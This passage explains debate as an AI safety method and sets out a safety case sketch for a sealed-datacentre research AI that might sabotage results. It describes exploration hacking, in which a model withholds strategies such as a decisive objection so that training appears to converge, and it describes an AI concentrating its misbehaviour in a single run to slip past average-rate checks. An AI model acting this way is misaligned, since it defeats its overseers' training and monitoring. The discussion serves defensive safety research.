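More generally, k bad verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, where d is the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner would make with a perfect judge. In ordinary learning, the share of wrong answers eventually approaches the share of bad feedback, but with debate it may stay several times higher. These are worst cases, but they suggest that training with a judge who is right 95% of the time may not produce a model that is right that often.

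### What would a developer have to show?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. The system works in a sealed datacentre for a fixed period, for instance 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They would have to defend four claims:

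1. Training has reached something close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the system is in use.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

In a local equilibrium, neither debater gains from small changes to its strategy. Little improvement from further training, as in the DeepMind experiment, is evidence of a local equilibrium. In a global equilibrium, neither debater would gain from any change, however large. Buhl and colleagues think the main obstacle to reaching one is exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying strategies that would earn high rewards so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a critic might know a decisive objection but never raise it, and training would then appear to have converged.

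Their sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards. One idea is to stop training the builder and continue training the critic against it. If the builder's reward hardly falls, the critic has probably not been holding back a strong objection. Another is to sample many answers from a trusted model and check that the trained model does at least as well as the best of them. Buhl and colleagues also hope to find signs of missed rewards in the model's weights.

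They do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee. Training the critic further could miss the problem if the critic kept avoiding the same objection. The approach does give developers a clear target, because they would look for missing reward instead of trying to define scheming. But more exploration helps only if the judge rewards the right things. Without a word limit, for example, Bob explored successfully and found that long critiques beat the judge.

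To keep the system honest after deployment, Buhl and colleagues would keep running debates on its answers and actions and retraining it on the results. The system would then face the same incentives as in training, so its good behaviour would not have to last without them. This works only when a few bad actions before the next update cannot do serious damage. The method could be used for research that others will check, but not for a system that could cause a disaster with one command.

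Low stakes also require that errors cannot accumulate. Suppose each run involves 1,000 actions, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. The average run contains only 10, but 100 runs at that rate allow 1,000 bad actions, and a system that chose when to misbehave could put 50 of them into one run. Buhl and colleagues would reset the datacentre between runs and put each finished paper through several further debates. To rule out sabotage, developers would also need a limit on the errors in any single run, which an average error rate does not provide. Buhl and colleagues say that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.
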